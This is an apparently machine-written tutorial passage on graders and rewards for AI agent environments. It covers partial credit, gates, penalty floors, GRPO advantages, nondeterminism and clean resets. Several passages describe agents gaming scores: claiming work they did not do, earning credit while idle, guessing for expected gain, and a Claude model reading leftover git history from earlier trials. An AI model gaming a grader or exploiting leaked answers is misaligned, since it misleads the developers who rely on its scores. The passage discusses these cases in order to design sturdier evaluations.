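# Graders and reward functions for AI agent environments: deterministic scores, partial-progress reward and penalties for loops and destructive actions

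## How an agent environment turns behaviour into a score

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can query a database, edit a file or send a message, then look at the result and act again. An agent environment is the real or simulated system the agent acts in, including its tools, its data and its rules for starting and ending an attempt. Developers use environments to compare agents on the same tasks and to train them. Both uses require a score for how well each attempt went, usually between 0 for nothing achieved and 1 for a task fully done. The program that produces the score is called the grader.

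Writing a grader means deciding in advance, in code, what counts as good work. Even a routine office task shows where that gets difficult.

### The customer table

A company keeps a table of 100 customer records. Ten customers have two records each, and the other 80 records are sound. The agent must merge the duplicates, leave every other record as it is, and write a short report giving the number of customers that remain. Its instructions don't include the number of duplicates. The agent has 40 steps, and each tool call uses one.

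| | At the start | Required at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 20 records in 10 pairs | 10 records, one for each pair |
| Other records | 80 | the same 80, every field unchanged |
| Size of the table | 100 | 90 |
| Report | none | a report with the total, 90 |
| Steps | 0 used | at most 40 used |

The agent has seven tools: read a page of 20 records, look up one record, merge two records, edit a record, delete a record, write the report, and finish. When it merges a pair, it chooses which of the two customer numbers survives. Reading all five pages, merging ten pairs, writing the report and finishing takes 17 steps, so the limit allows for some rechecking and a few mistakes. An agent could also do each merge by hand, using the edit tool to copy the missing fields across and then deleting the leftover record. That takes 27 steps and produces the same table.

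### One episode, from reset to grade

An episode is one attempt at a task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial", and "rollout" is common in training code. The episode begins with a reset, which restores the 100 original records, removes any report from an earlier attempt and returns the first observation.

An observation is what the environment shows the agent, which is normally much less than the environment contains. For example, one page of the customer table shows 20 of its 100 records. The environment also contains the list of true duplicate pairs, which the grader uses as its answer key and no tool should reveal to the agent.

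The agent replies with an action, a structured command such as "merge record 17 into record 62". The environment carries it out and returns the next observation, and the agent acts again. OpenEnv is an open-source framework from Meta and Hugging Face for building such environments. According to OpenEnv's *Concepts*, each step returns the new observation, a numeric reward, a flag for whether the episode has ended, and some metadata.

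An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the difference matters when explaining a low score. Gymnasium, the Python interface on which OpenEnv's designers modelled theirs, has separate flags for the two, as AI Engineer's *rl environments and simulators* explains. Termination means the task reached its own end, for instance because the agent called the finish tool. Truncation means an outside limit cut the attempt short, as happens after step 40. A truncated agent may have been one call away from a perfect result or may have spent 35 calls rereading the first page.

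After an episode ends, the grader scores it using the final state (what the environment contains at that point), the trajectory (the full record of every action, observation and reward), or both.

A grader should check the final state rather than rely on what the agent claims to have done. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying that the flight is booked, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database. In the customer task, a closing message about ten successful merges should earn nothing, because the grader can count the merges in the table. The agent's written report is slightly awkward to grade because the agent's own words are part of the final state. The grader has to compare the written total with 90 and check the table separately, because an agent could write "90" without merging any customers.

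The final state also leaves out some of what the agent did. Suppose the agent overwrites the email address in record 57, one of the 80 sound records, then notices the mistake and restores the old address. The finished table has no errors, and only the trajectory shows the overwriting. In a live system, a message meant for the customer might already have gone to the wrong address. The table wouldn't show twenty readings of the same page either. A designer who wants to penalise such behaviour needs a grader that checks the trajectory as well.

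### Score and reward

The score is the number developers report, and the reward is the number a training algorithm optimizes. The two are often equal in simple environments, but they can differ.

Suppose the agent merges eight of the ten pairs, damages nothing and runs out of steps before writing the report. A sparse reward, given only at the end and only for full success, would be 0. Partial credit, a single score calculated at the end for a partly completed task, might be 0.8 if the designer counts pairs and ignores the report. A step reward is given for single actions, so the agent might receive 0.1 at each correct merge. Step rewards are also called dense rewards because they give the agent feedback before the episode ends. They add up to the same total as partial credit in this example, but partial credit arrives only once, at the end.

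A developer could train on the step rewards and report only whether the whole task succeeded. *OpenEnv Submission Checklist*, by Nitish, a participant in a 2026 OpenEnv competition, sets out a log format that keeps these numbers separate. The closing line gives one score for the episode, followed by a list of all the step rewards. The score is the sum of the step rewards divided by the largest possible sum, limited to the range 0 to 1. For the episode above, that is 0.8 divided by 1.0, or 0.8.

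Frameworks differ in when and where they compute the reward. *the ultimate guide to rl environments*, based on building one environment in six frameworks, found rewards computed after each tool call, after each step, after the whole episode, and in scoring functions outside the environment. In the environment library from Prime Intellect, an AI company, reward functions typically return numbers between 0 and 1. A "rubric" combines them into a final reward and tracks other metrics separately. OpenEnv computes the reward inside the environment and also calls the component that does this a rubric.

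In an example from Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, the trainer resets the environment, lets the model call tools until it stops or reaches the length limit, and then reads the environment's reward once, before the next reset. The training algorithm therefore receives one number per episode, however many the environment produced.

### What training does with the reward

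In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-reward attempts more probable and those in low-reward attempts less probable. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) compares this with supervised fine-tuning, the older approach, in which a teacher model writes good trajectories and the agent learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the agent sees no correct solution and has to discover for itself which actions earn reward. This is why the method is attractive and why errors in the reward are so damaging.

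A training algorithm needs a baseline to interpret a reward, because 0.6 is a poor result on an easy task but may be the model's best yet on a hard one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm, gets its baseline by training a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. This takes a good deal of memory and computing time. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for training a mathematics model, has no critic. It runs the same task several times and uses the other attempts as the baseline.

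For one task, the algorithm samples a group of $N$ complete episodes from the same starting point, and the grader gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$. Each episode then receives an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_N)}$$

The advantage is the episode's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes an episode's actions more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the model.

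Suppose eight agents attempt the customer table under a sparse reward and one succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the successful episode gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the seven failures about −0.38. If four had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A rare success therefore influences the update more than a common one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, since the standard deviation is small and the advantages grow when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* has a setting that turns off division by the standard deviation, but the size of each update then depends on the raw scale of the rewards.

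Under this formula, if all eight episodes earn the same reward, whether 0 or 1, every reward equals the mean and the group gives the model nothing to learn from. Hugging Face's trainer logs how often this happens. Adding the same amount to every reward in the group also changes nothing, so a penalty of 0.1 has no effect if all eight episodes incur it. Because of the division, small differences can count as much as large ones. Seven episodes at 0.80 and one at 0.81 produce the same advantages as seven failures and one success. When episodes are otherwise tied, an extra 0.01 for something minor, such as a tidier report, can therefore affect training as strongly as the task itself.

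Plain GRPO also gives every action in an episode the same advantage. Suppose an agent merges all ten pairs correctly and then writes "91" in the report. Under a sparse reward the episode fails, and if another episode in its group succeeded, the update makes the ten good merges less probable along with the bad report. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that the algorithm works the same way on a single answer as on a long chain of tool calls, but that an agent's reward may arrive only after dozens of exchanges, making it much harder to tell which ones deserved the credit. Long episodes also slow training, since each group needs several of them. The paper calls this kind of training infeasible for machine-learning tasks in which the agent's code takes minutes to run, and it shrinks the tasks so that they execute more than 13 times faster.

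Plain GRPO with a reward at the end is common. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) notes that many practical environments report only success or failure when the episode is over, and that GRPO can be applied to them directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GRPO as fast becoming the standard for training agents. In November 2026, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* still used outcome-only GRPO for its main experiments. It also tested PPO and GiGPO, a method that derives denser signals from the final reward, to see whether the findings held more widely. The findings held for all three algorithms, with the trained models staying ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts per task grew.

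### The OpenEnv brief

In spring 2026 a programming competition in India asked thousands of developers to write graders and rewards of this sort. Meta hosted the event with Hugging Face and PyTorch, according to PyTorch's *OpenEnv AI Hackathon*, with an online first round from 25 March and a 48-hour final in Bangalore on 25 and 26 April. The organisers' public page, Scaler's *India's Biggest MEGA AI Hackathon* (2026), describes the first-round task as building a small environment "with defined tasks, graders, and reward logic". In March, Scaler's participant dashboard listed a planned 20,000 teams, of which 3,000 would advance.

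The detailed requirements come from copies that participants uploaded with their projects. The fullest is TokenTraveler's *Round 1 — Problem Statement*. It requires at least three tasks of rising difficulty, each with a programmatic grader that returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0 by clear, deterministic criteria. It separately requires a reward function that gives a signal over the full trajectory, rewards partial progress, and "penalizes clearly undesirable behavior (e.g. infinite loops, destructive actions)". Another participant's copy, *problem statement*, lists the same requirements in slightly different words. Because the two agree, they are probably close to what the organisers issued. However, both copies rule out games and ask for work that people really do, such as data cleaning, whereas the sample problem on the March dashboard was a mini-game. The sample was probably only a placeholder.

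Participants' own checklists are less reliable as a guide to the rules. Nitish's bars language models from acting as judges for the main score and treats pass-or-fail graders as grounds for disqualification on the harder tasks. TokenTraveler's copy contains neither rule. It does disqualify graders that always return the same score. It also gives task and grader quality 25% of the marks and environment design, which includes the reward, another 20%, and it has engineers from Meta and Hugging Face check the best entries for exploits. (A different OpenEnv hackathon, in San Francisco on 7 and 8 March, had other priorities: the *OpenEnv Hackathon Participant Guide* gives storytelling 30% and the reward and training set-up 10%.)

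The brief mentions loops and destructive actions but doesn't define them. A workable definition of a loop is a tool call that repeats an earlier one with the same arguments and returns the same observation, such as rereading page 3 of the customer table when nothing on it has changed. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or corrupts something the task did not require changing, especially if nobody can undo it. Deleting one of the 80 sound records is destructive, but merging a true pair is not, because the task requires removing the extra record. The organisers let each team set the size of the penalties.

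## Combining checks into a number between 0 and 1

Grading the customer table takes at least three checks: whether the ten pairs have become ten records, whether the other 80 records are unchanged, and whether the report gives 90. The designer then needs a rule to combine the three results into one number. The same episode can score 0 under one reasonable rule and 0.78 under another.

### What a grader can check

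The most dependable checks read the final state. A query can count the customer records and compare each sound one with its original. In a coding task, the grader runs unit tests. Anthropic explains that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in Python projects, uses two groups of tests. Some fail before the fix and must pass afterwards. Others already pass and must still pass after the fix, so an agent can't succeed by repairing one function and breaking another. Text matching takes less effort but is less precise. For example, a search for "90" in the customer report misses "ninety" and accepts "90 records deleted".

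Other checks examine the trajectory for particular tool calls and arguments, or count turns. Anthropic's sketch of a grader for a refund request combines both kinds of check. The database must show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. The transcript must show that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and took at most ten turns. A language model judges whether the agent was sympathetic, because a query can't assess that.

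Anthropic nonetheless advises designers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Agents regularly find valid routes that the designer didn't foresee, and a check for a fixed sequence of tool calls marks those routes as failures. For the customer table, a grader that counts merge calls would give no credit to an agent that does the merges by hand, although the finished table is identical. Path checks still make sense where the user cares about the path itself. In a refund task, for example, verifying identity before paying out is part of the job, and the refund record alone doesn't show whether it happened.

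*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026), a benchmark of 300 browser tasks, labels each criterion as an action or an outcome. In one task, the agent must create a file called "Client Meeting Update". Two of the four criteria are actions (the agent viewed the chat history, the agent typed the file name) and two are outcomes (the file exists, its text gives the new meeting day). Checking that the agent typed the name adds little information once the grader has found a file with that name, yet this check counts for a quarter of the partial score.

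When a criterion has no single unambiguous answer, Kerboua and colleagues apply several graders in turn. Code checks the database or the answer text, then a pattern matcher checks the pages visited and the actions taken, and finally a language model reads the trajectory. The criterion passes if any grader accepts the result. This credits correct but unexpected solutions, but each extra grader can only add passes, so a lenient model at the end inflates the score. The model they chose agreed with human annotators on 89.5% of criteria.

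### Four combination rules

Let $c_1, \dots, c_n$ be the results of the checks, each between 0 and 1. Under the strictest rule, every check is pass or fail and all must pass:

$$S = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

A weighted sum gives each check a share of the score, with weights that add up to 1:

$$S = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_nc_n$$

A gate is a check $g$, worth 0 or 1, that multiplies everything else. If it fails, the whole score is 0:

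$$S = g \times (w_1c_1 + \dots + w_nc_n)$$

An ordered pipeline runs several such gates in order. The grader stops and returns 0 at the first failure, and an episode that passes every gate gets the score of the last stage.

The table applies the four rules to five customer-table episodes. The weighted sum gives up to 0.6, in proportion to the share of pairs merged, plus 0.3 for leaving all 80 sound records unchanged and 0.1 for a correct report. The gate version uses the check on sound records as a gate and assigns weights of 0.8 to the pairs and 0.2 to the report. The pipeline adds a second gate, which requires at least half of the pairs to be merged. The weights are only for illustration.

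| Episode | All must pass | Weighted sum | Gate | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eight pairs merged, no report | 0 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Everything correct except one damaged sound record | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| "90" in the report, no merges | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the most common problem with a weighted sum. The 80 sound records are unchanged at the reset, so an agent that calls the finish tool immediately gets 0.30 for a condition that was already met. A designer can catch this by running the grader on the untouched starting state, where any credit is unearned.

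Weighted sums can also reward guessing. Suppose the agent is sure of four pairs and only suspects six others. Merging all six could gain 0.36 and can lose at most 0.30, however many of the merges are wrong. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes the same imbalance in rubrics for written answers, which list many things an answer should contain and few it must avoid. As a result, answers become padded and error-prone. In the paper's method, the judging model raises the weight of each "avoid" item until the penalty for violating it at least equals what the answer could gain by adding more content.

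A gate removes both problems but is severe, since one wrong email address cancels the credit for ten good merges. Kerboua and colleagues use a milder rule, in which a criterion counts as failed if any of its prerequisites fails, while unrelated criteria keep their credit. If the report check depended on finishing the merges, the agent that wrote "90" without merging anything would lose only the credit for its report.

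### The same rules in OpenEnv

Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, the OpenEnv tutorial on reward code, builds these rules from small objects. A rubric takes an action and the observation that followed it, and returns a number. Three containers, `WeightedSum`, `Gate` and `Sequential`, wrap other rubrics. With three checks of the designer's own, the pipeline in the table becomes:

```python
Sequential(
    Gate(SoundRecordsUnchanged()),
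    Gate(PairsMerged(), threshold=0.5),
    WeightedSum([PairsMerged(), ReportCorrect()],
                weights=[0.8, 0.2]),
)
```

In the episode with eight pairs and no report, the first gate returns 1. The second computes 0.8 and returns it unchanged because it is above the gate's threshold. The weighted sum returns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.64, and `Sequential` also returns 0.64 because it keeps only the last child's score.

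The names of these containers could mislead a designer. A failed gate returns 0 to whatever contains it, so it controls the whole score only if it sits at the top or inside a `Sequential`. Inside a `WeightedSum`, it loses only its own weight. The tutorial's logging example gives 0.2 to a compile gate, 0.5 to tests and 0.3 to a style check that only looks for runs of blank lines. An empty submission fails the compile check and every test but still earns 0.3 because it has no blank lines.

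OpenEnv's source code also shows that `Sequential` stops only when a child returns exactly 0. A check that returns −0.5 for damage doesn't stop it, and unless that check comes last, the next child's score replaces the −0.5. `WeightedSum` requires its weights to add up to 1 but doesn't require the results to lie between 0 and 1, and none of the containers clamps its output to that range. Hugging Face's *DIPG Safety Environment (DIPGSafetyEnv)*, an OpenEnv environment for questions about a childhood brain tumour, uses scores outside the range. For example, a wrongly formatted answer gets −10 and skips every other check, while a correctly formatted one gets +10 and goes on to the other checks. The designers put the format check first because agents were struggling to learn the format and the reasoning at the same time. Anyone who needs a score from 0 to 1 has to convert the result.

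OpenEnv normally runs the rubric after every step, but a check on the finished table should run only at the end. `TrajectoryRubric` stores each action and observation, returns 0 while the episode is running, and calls the designer's scoring function once an observation is marked "done". The scoring function can apply the pipeline above to the last step or search the whole record for damage that the agent later repaired. A second function then assigns a reward to each step. In OpenEnv's discounted version with a factor of 0.99, the last step of a perfect 17-step episode gets 1 and the first gets 0.85.

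The scoring function runs only if the flag is set. If the environment set it only when the agent called the finish tool, an agent that merged eight pairs and then reached the 40-step limit would score 0, so the environment must also set the flag on truncation.

### Partial credit or full completion

Benchmarks differ in whether they give credit for unfinished work. *InclusionMed* (2026) compares models on several medical benchmarks, including one that requires every checkpoint in a case to pass and another that reports a mean with partial credit.

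The main argument for all-or-nothing scoring is that users want finished work. Kerboua and colleagues describe an agent that gathered order and contact details from two applications and prepared a sales order in a third, but reached its step limit with the order still marked "Not Saved", so the company had no order. Partial credit also depends on weights that someone has to make up, and it can understate the differences between agents. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 long computer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The best agent completed 20.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 8.3%, a ratio of about 2.5. Their partial scores were 54.8% and 41.5%, a ratio of 1.3.

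However, pass-or-fail scoring loses more information as tasks get longer. *OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would complete only about a quarter of its tasks ($0.95^{27} \approx 0.25$). Real failures come in clusters, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but *OSWorld 2.0* adopted partial scores because a binary score treats an agent that missed one final verification like an agent that made no progress. Anthropic makes the same point about a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. In *WebArena-Pro*, 375 of the 633 failed runs by coding agents had earned some partial credit, but all 633 count the same in the success rate.

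The choice between completion and partial score can change which agent ranks first. On *OSWorld 2.0*, with several tool calls allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on partial score, 49.5% to 48.9%. On *WebArena-Pro*, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol tied at 62.3% success, but Codex led 75.0% to 73.5% on partial score. Gaps of a point or so may be noise. Opus 4.7's lead in completed tasks is larger, and it matters more to anyone who wants the work done. Both benchmarks use completion as the main result and report partial score alongside it, which seems right. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* similarly recommends that training code keep a single pass-or-fail number if it captures everything of interest, and otherwise return the component scores along with the overall one.

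Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, an early benchmark of office work in a simulated software firm, put both considerations into one number. Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points, and the score is

$$S = 0.5 \times \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{points available}} + 0.5 \times S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if every checkpoint passes and 0 otherwise. Half of the score is thus reserved for finishing.

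The reserve prevents an agent from getting a high average from tasks it never completes. Suppose one agent completes the first of two tasks and earns no points on the second, while another earns 60% of the points on both. The second agent leads 0.60 to 0.50 on points alone. With the reserve, the first still scores 0.50, but the second drops to 0.30. In the paper's updated results, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and scored 39.3% by the formula. That works out to about 48% of the available points on average, and about 26% on the tasks it failed.

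Under this formula, the last checkpoint is worth its own points plus 0.5, so one faulty check can remove more than half of an agent's score. A pass mark also makes the result jump at a single point. *AgencyBench* (2026) scores tasks from 0 to 10 and counts 60% as a pass. With that pass mark and the gate rule above, the agent that merged eight pairs and wrote no report would pass with 0.64, just as a perfect agent would pass with 1.

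Having too few checkpoints makes it hard to see where a run broke down. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) criticises *TheAgentCompany* for this, because its tasks often have fewer than three checkpoints, each worth many points. The wealth-management benchmark uses three to five per task, to distinguish an agent that can't find the file from one that gets the calculation wrong. In training, partial credit can also separate episodes that would otherwise all score 0.

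### When a penalty meets the floor

The rules so far only add credit or withhold it. Many graders also subtract points for harm, and a subtraction can push the result below 0. The usual fix is to clamp the score at 0:

$$S = \max(0, \text{base} - \text{penalty})$$

If the score uses the 0.8 to 0.2 weights without the gate and subtracts 0.1 for every destructive action, an agent that merges two pairs has a base of 0.16. Its first destructive action lowers the score to 0.06 and its second lowers it to 0. Later ones don't reduce the score because it can't go below 0. The penalty therefore stops working on episodes that are already going badly, where it is most needed. A gate has the same problem, since further destructive actions can't lower the score of an episode that has already failed it.

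Benchmarks differ in how they treat scores that penalties would push below zero. *NPCBench* (2026), which tests models on the care of nasopharyngeal cancer, marks each consultation out of 10 and subtracts two points for a major error and one for a minor error, with a minimum score of 0. A response that earns four points before deductions therefore scores 0 whether it makes two major errors or five.

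HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, and accounts differ on when scores are clipped to the range 0 to 1. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips the score of each response. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the official procedure allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the mean, and *InclusionMed* reports the same for the later HealthBench Professional. Scores of 0.8 and −0.4, for example, give 0.4 if each is clipped before averaging and 0.2 if only the mean is clipped. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark for Saudi dialect and culture, doesn't clip at all, on the grounds that a wrong answer that also contains fabrications is misleading as well as unhelpful.

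A floor can also distort rankings. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) tested several ways of clipping rubric scores before ranking candidate answers. In one setting, a floor fixed at 0 put 19.65% of the groups in exactly the right order, compared with 40.53% when scores were clipped only from above. The test used written answers rather than agent episodes, and the effect varied with the judge and the dataset.

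A designer who needs a score between 0 and 1 can get one without a floor. Let $r$ be the base minus the penalty, and let $P$ be the largest total penalty that an episode can incur. Then $r$ lies between $-P$ and 1. Adding $P$ moves the lowest possible value to 0, and dividing by $1+P$ brings the highest back to 1:

$$S = \frac{r+P}{1+P}$$

A larger $r$ always gives a larger $S$, so results keep their ranking and different results never tie. In the customer task, 40 steps allow at most 40 destructive actions, so $P = 4$.

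| Episode | $r$ | Clamped at 0 | $(r+4)/5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| Eight pairs merged, no report | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.928 |
| Nothing done | 0 | 0 | 0.800 |
| Two pairs merged, two destructive actions | −0.04 | 0 | 0.792 |
| Two pairs merged, 20 destructive actions | −1.84 | 0 | 0.432 |

The last three rows now have different scores, but an idle agent scores 0.80, which leaves only the top fifth of the scale for everything between doing nothing and a perfect run. Capping the total penalty at 1 would lower the idle score to 0.50, but destructive actions after the tenth would again add no penalty.

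*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial reasoning, offers an equivalent formula as an alternative to its ordinary score. It subtracts the lowest possible point total from both the points earned and the maximum. One reason the paper gives is that the rescaled score doesn't depend on how a criterion is worded. A designer can write "damaged a record" as a criterion worth −3 or "damaged no record" as one worth +3, and the choice changes an ordinary average but not the rescaled score. The idle agent scores 0.80 because rescaling turns every penalty into credit for avoiding harm, and an agent that does nothing gets all of that credit, just as it got 0.30 under the weighted sum.

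Rescaling doesn't affect training with plain GRPO, because the added $P$ and the division by $1+P$ both cancel out of the advantage. A developer can therefore train directly on $r$, even when it is negative. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, rescaling with $P = 4$ would shrink every advantage to a fifth. Clamping does affect training, because it gives the episodes with two and with 20 destructive actions the same advantage. Published results should include the idle agent's score, since a reader who sees 0.79 is unlikely to guess that doing nothing earns 0.80.

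## Making the same behaviour always get the same score

Suppose a developer runs the same agent twice on the customer table, and the gate rule gives 1.00 the first time and 0.64 the second. The agent may have acted differently, because a language model's output is partly random. The environment may have behaved differently, perhaps because a merge call timed out. Or the agent may have done the same thing both times and the grader scored it differently. A deterministic grader always returns the same score for the same episode record, which rules out only the last explanation.

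The results should include variation in the agent's behaviour, because users will experience it too. Variation caused by the environment or the grader is measurement error, and a developer should remove as much of it as possible.

### How much the agent varies

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, resets the software to the same state before every run. One agent's scores on a single task still ranged from 0.000 to 0.679.

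Such differences partly average out over a whole benchmark. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model, settings and agent software, running each one ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so a lead of two or three points in a single run may be luck. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

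Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the agents repeatable. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one. In one set-up, the standard deviation between runs of Qwen3-32B was 0.7 points at its usual temperature and 1.2 points at 0. Using 0 also lowered the share of tasks solved by another model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4%.

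Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains why a model can answer the same request differently even at temperature 0. The company sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always identical, but then 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The resulting small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines kept the order the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. A developer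 who rents a model through a web service usually can't make that change.

Consistent arithmetic can also help in training. The software that generates episodes and the software that trains the model on them normally round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the reward collapsed partway through training without a correction for this mismatch. When both calculations matched exactly, training ran smoothly with no correction. Even then, the episodes in a GRPO group still differ, because developers normally generate them at a temperature above 0.

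Evaluators usually deal with variation in the agent's behaviour by running each task several times and reporting how consistent the results are.

Two measures do this for pass-or-fail results. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

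Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. The chance that all three of its attempts succeed (pass^3) is $0.75^3$, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one does (pass@3) is about 98%. Pass@k suits a tool whose user can throw away bad attempts. Pass^k is more relevant to the customer table, because a company that runs the agent every week needs it to work every time.

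In practice $p$ is unknown. If $c$ of $m$ recorded runs succeeded, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate the two measures for each task by counting the ways to choose $k$ of those runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs, 35 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.29. Only one set contains no successes, so pass@3 is 0.99.

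A benchmark's pass@k and pass^k are averages over its tasks, and they cannot be calculated from the overall success rate alone. In one set-up, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. The actual gap between the two was much smaller because the agent solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

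### Keeping the environment the same

Data left over from one episode can raise or lower the score of the next. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history (the log of changes to the code) from earlier trials. The customer table task would have a similar fault if the reset restored the 100 records but left the old report in place. An agent that wrote nothing would then get credit for the "90" reported in the previous episode.

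The remedy is to give every episode a new container or a fresh copy of the database. A developer can test the reset by running an episode, resetting, and comparing a checksum of the whole environment with the original. The checksum should cover every location the agent can write to, even those the grader never reads. A clean reset doesn't remove answers that were there from the start. When Cursor sealed the git history and restricted internet access on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

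Randomness inside the environment needs a seed, a number that makes a random generator produce the same sequence each time. If the reset creates a new customer table for each task, the seed determines which records are duplicates, so the log should include the seed. All episodes in a GRPO group need the same seed, because otherwise an agent could earn a high advantage by getting an easier table.

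Some randomness is harder to notice. Python, for example, can loop through a set of names in a different order each time a program starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, screened coding tasks for such problems before training. They ran each task's known correct solution three times, with different seeds and the tests in shuffled order, and kept the task only if every run gave the same test results. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another. Most of the tasks discarded from the first collection had tests that depended on set order, Python's randomised hashing or time-zone conversion. Once screening with different seeds has exposed these faults, holding the seeds constant keeps the environment stable.

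Clocks and websites change even when nobody edits the environment. A check that a report has today's date can fail if the agent writes the report just before midnight and the grader runs just after, so the environment should supply a fixed date. For software downloads, Li and colleagues used a private mirror that always served the same versions. For other web requests, they recorded the responses once and replayed them, excluding any task that made a request with no matching recording. Going offline can make a grader consistently wrong, however. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that 6 of 15 previously accepted solutions failed when graded with an offline package store built around the reference solution, on tasks the researchers had selected for this risk.

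Memory limits can affect scores by more than the gap between leading models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource limits with the same Claude model, agent software and tasks. Three of the six show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
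|---|---|---|
| Exactly the benchmark's specification | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra memory, up to about three times the specification, mainly stopped brief spikes from killing the container. Most of the rescued episodes would have failed anyway, so the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the extra resources made the tasks easier. In one statistics task, some models began by installing large data-science packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others did the mathematics with Python's standard library. A tight limit favours approaches that use less memory, so choosing the limit is partly a decision about what to measure.

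Anthropic recommends setting two numbers for each task: the memory guaranteed to the container and a higher level at which the system kills it. The two levels should be close enough that scores at each differ by no more than chance. For Terminal-Bench, a kill level of three times the specification met that condition. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed, but didn't measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's servers were slower at busy times. A limit on steps, such as the customer task's limit of 40, avoids that problem because a slow server doesn't use up steps. Infrastructure can also change which tasks are counted. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reported results for two models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems.

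### When tools fail during training

An unreliable environment can also change what an agent learns. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on TravelPlanner, where an agent uses six search tools to plan a trip within a budget and other constraints. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, giving each tool call a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. They varied this chance from 0 to 10% across training runs, kept the reward and all other settings the same, and tested the resulting models with no injected failures.

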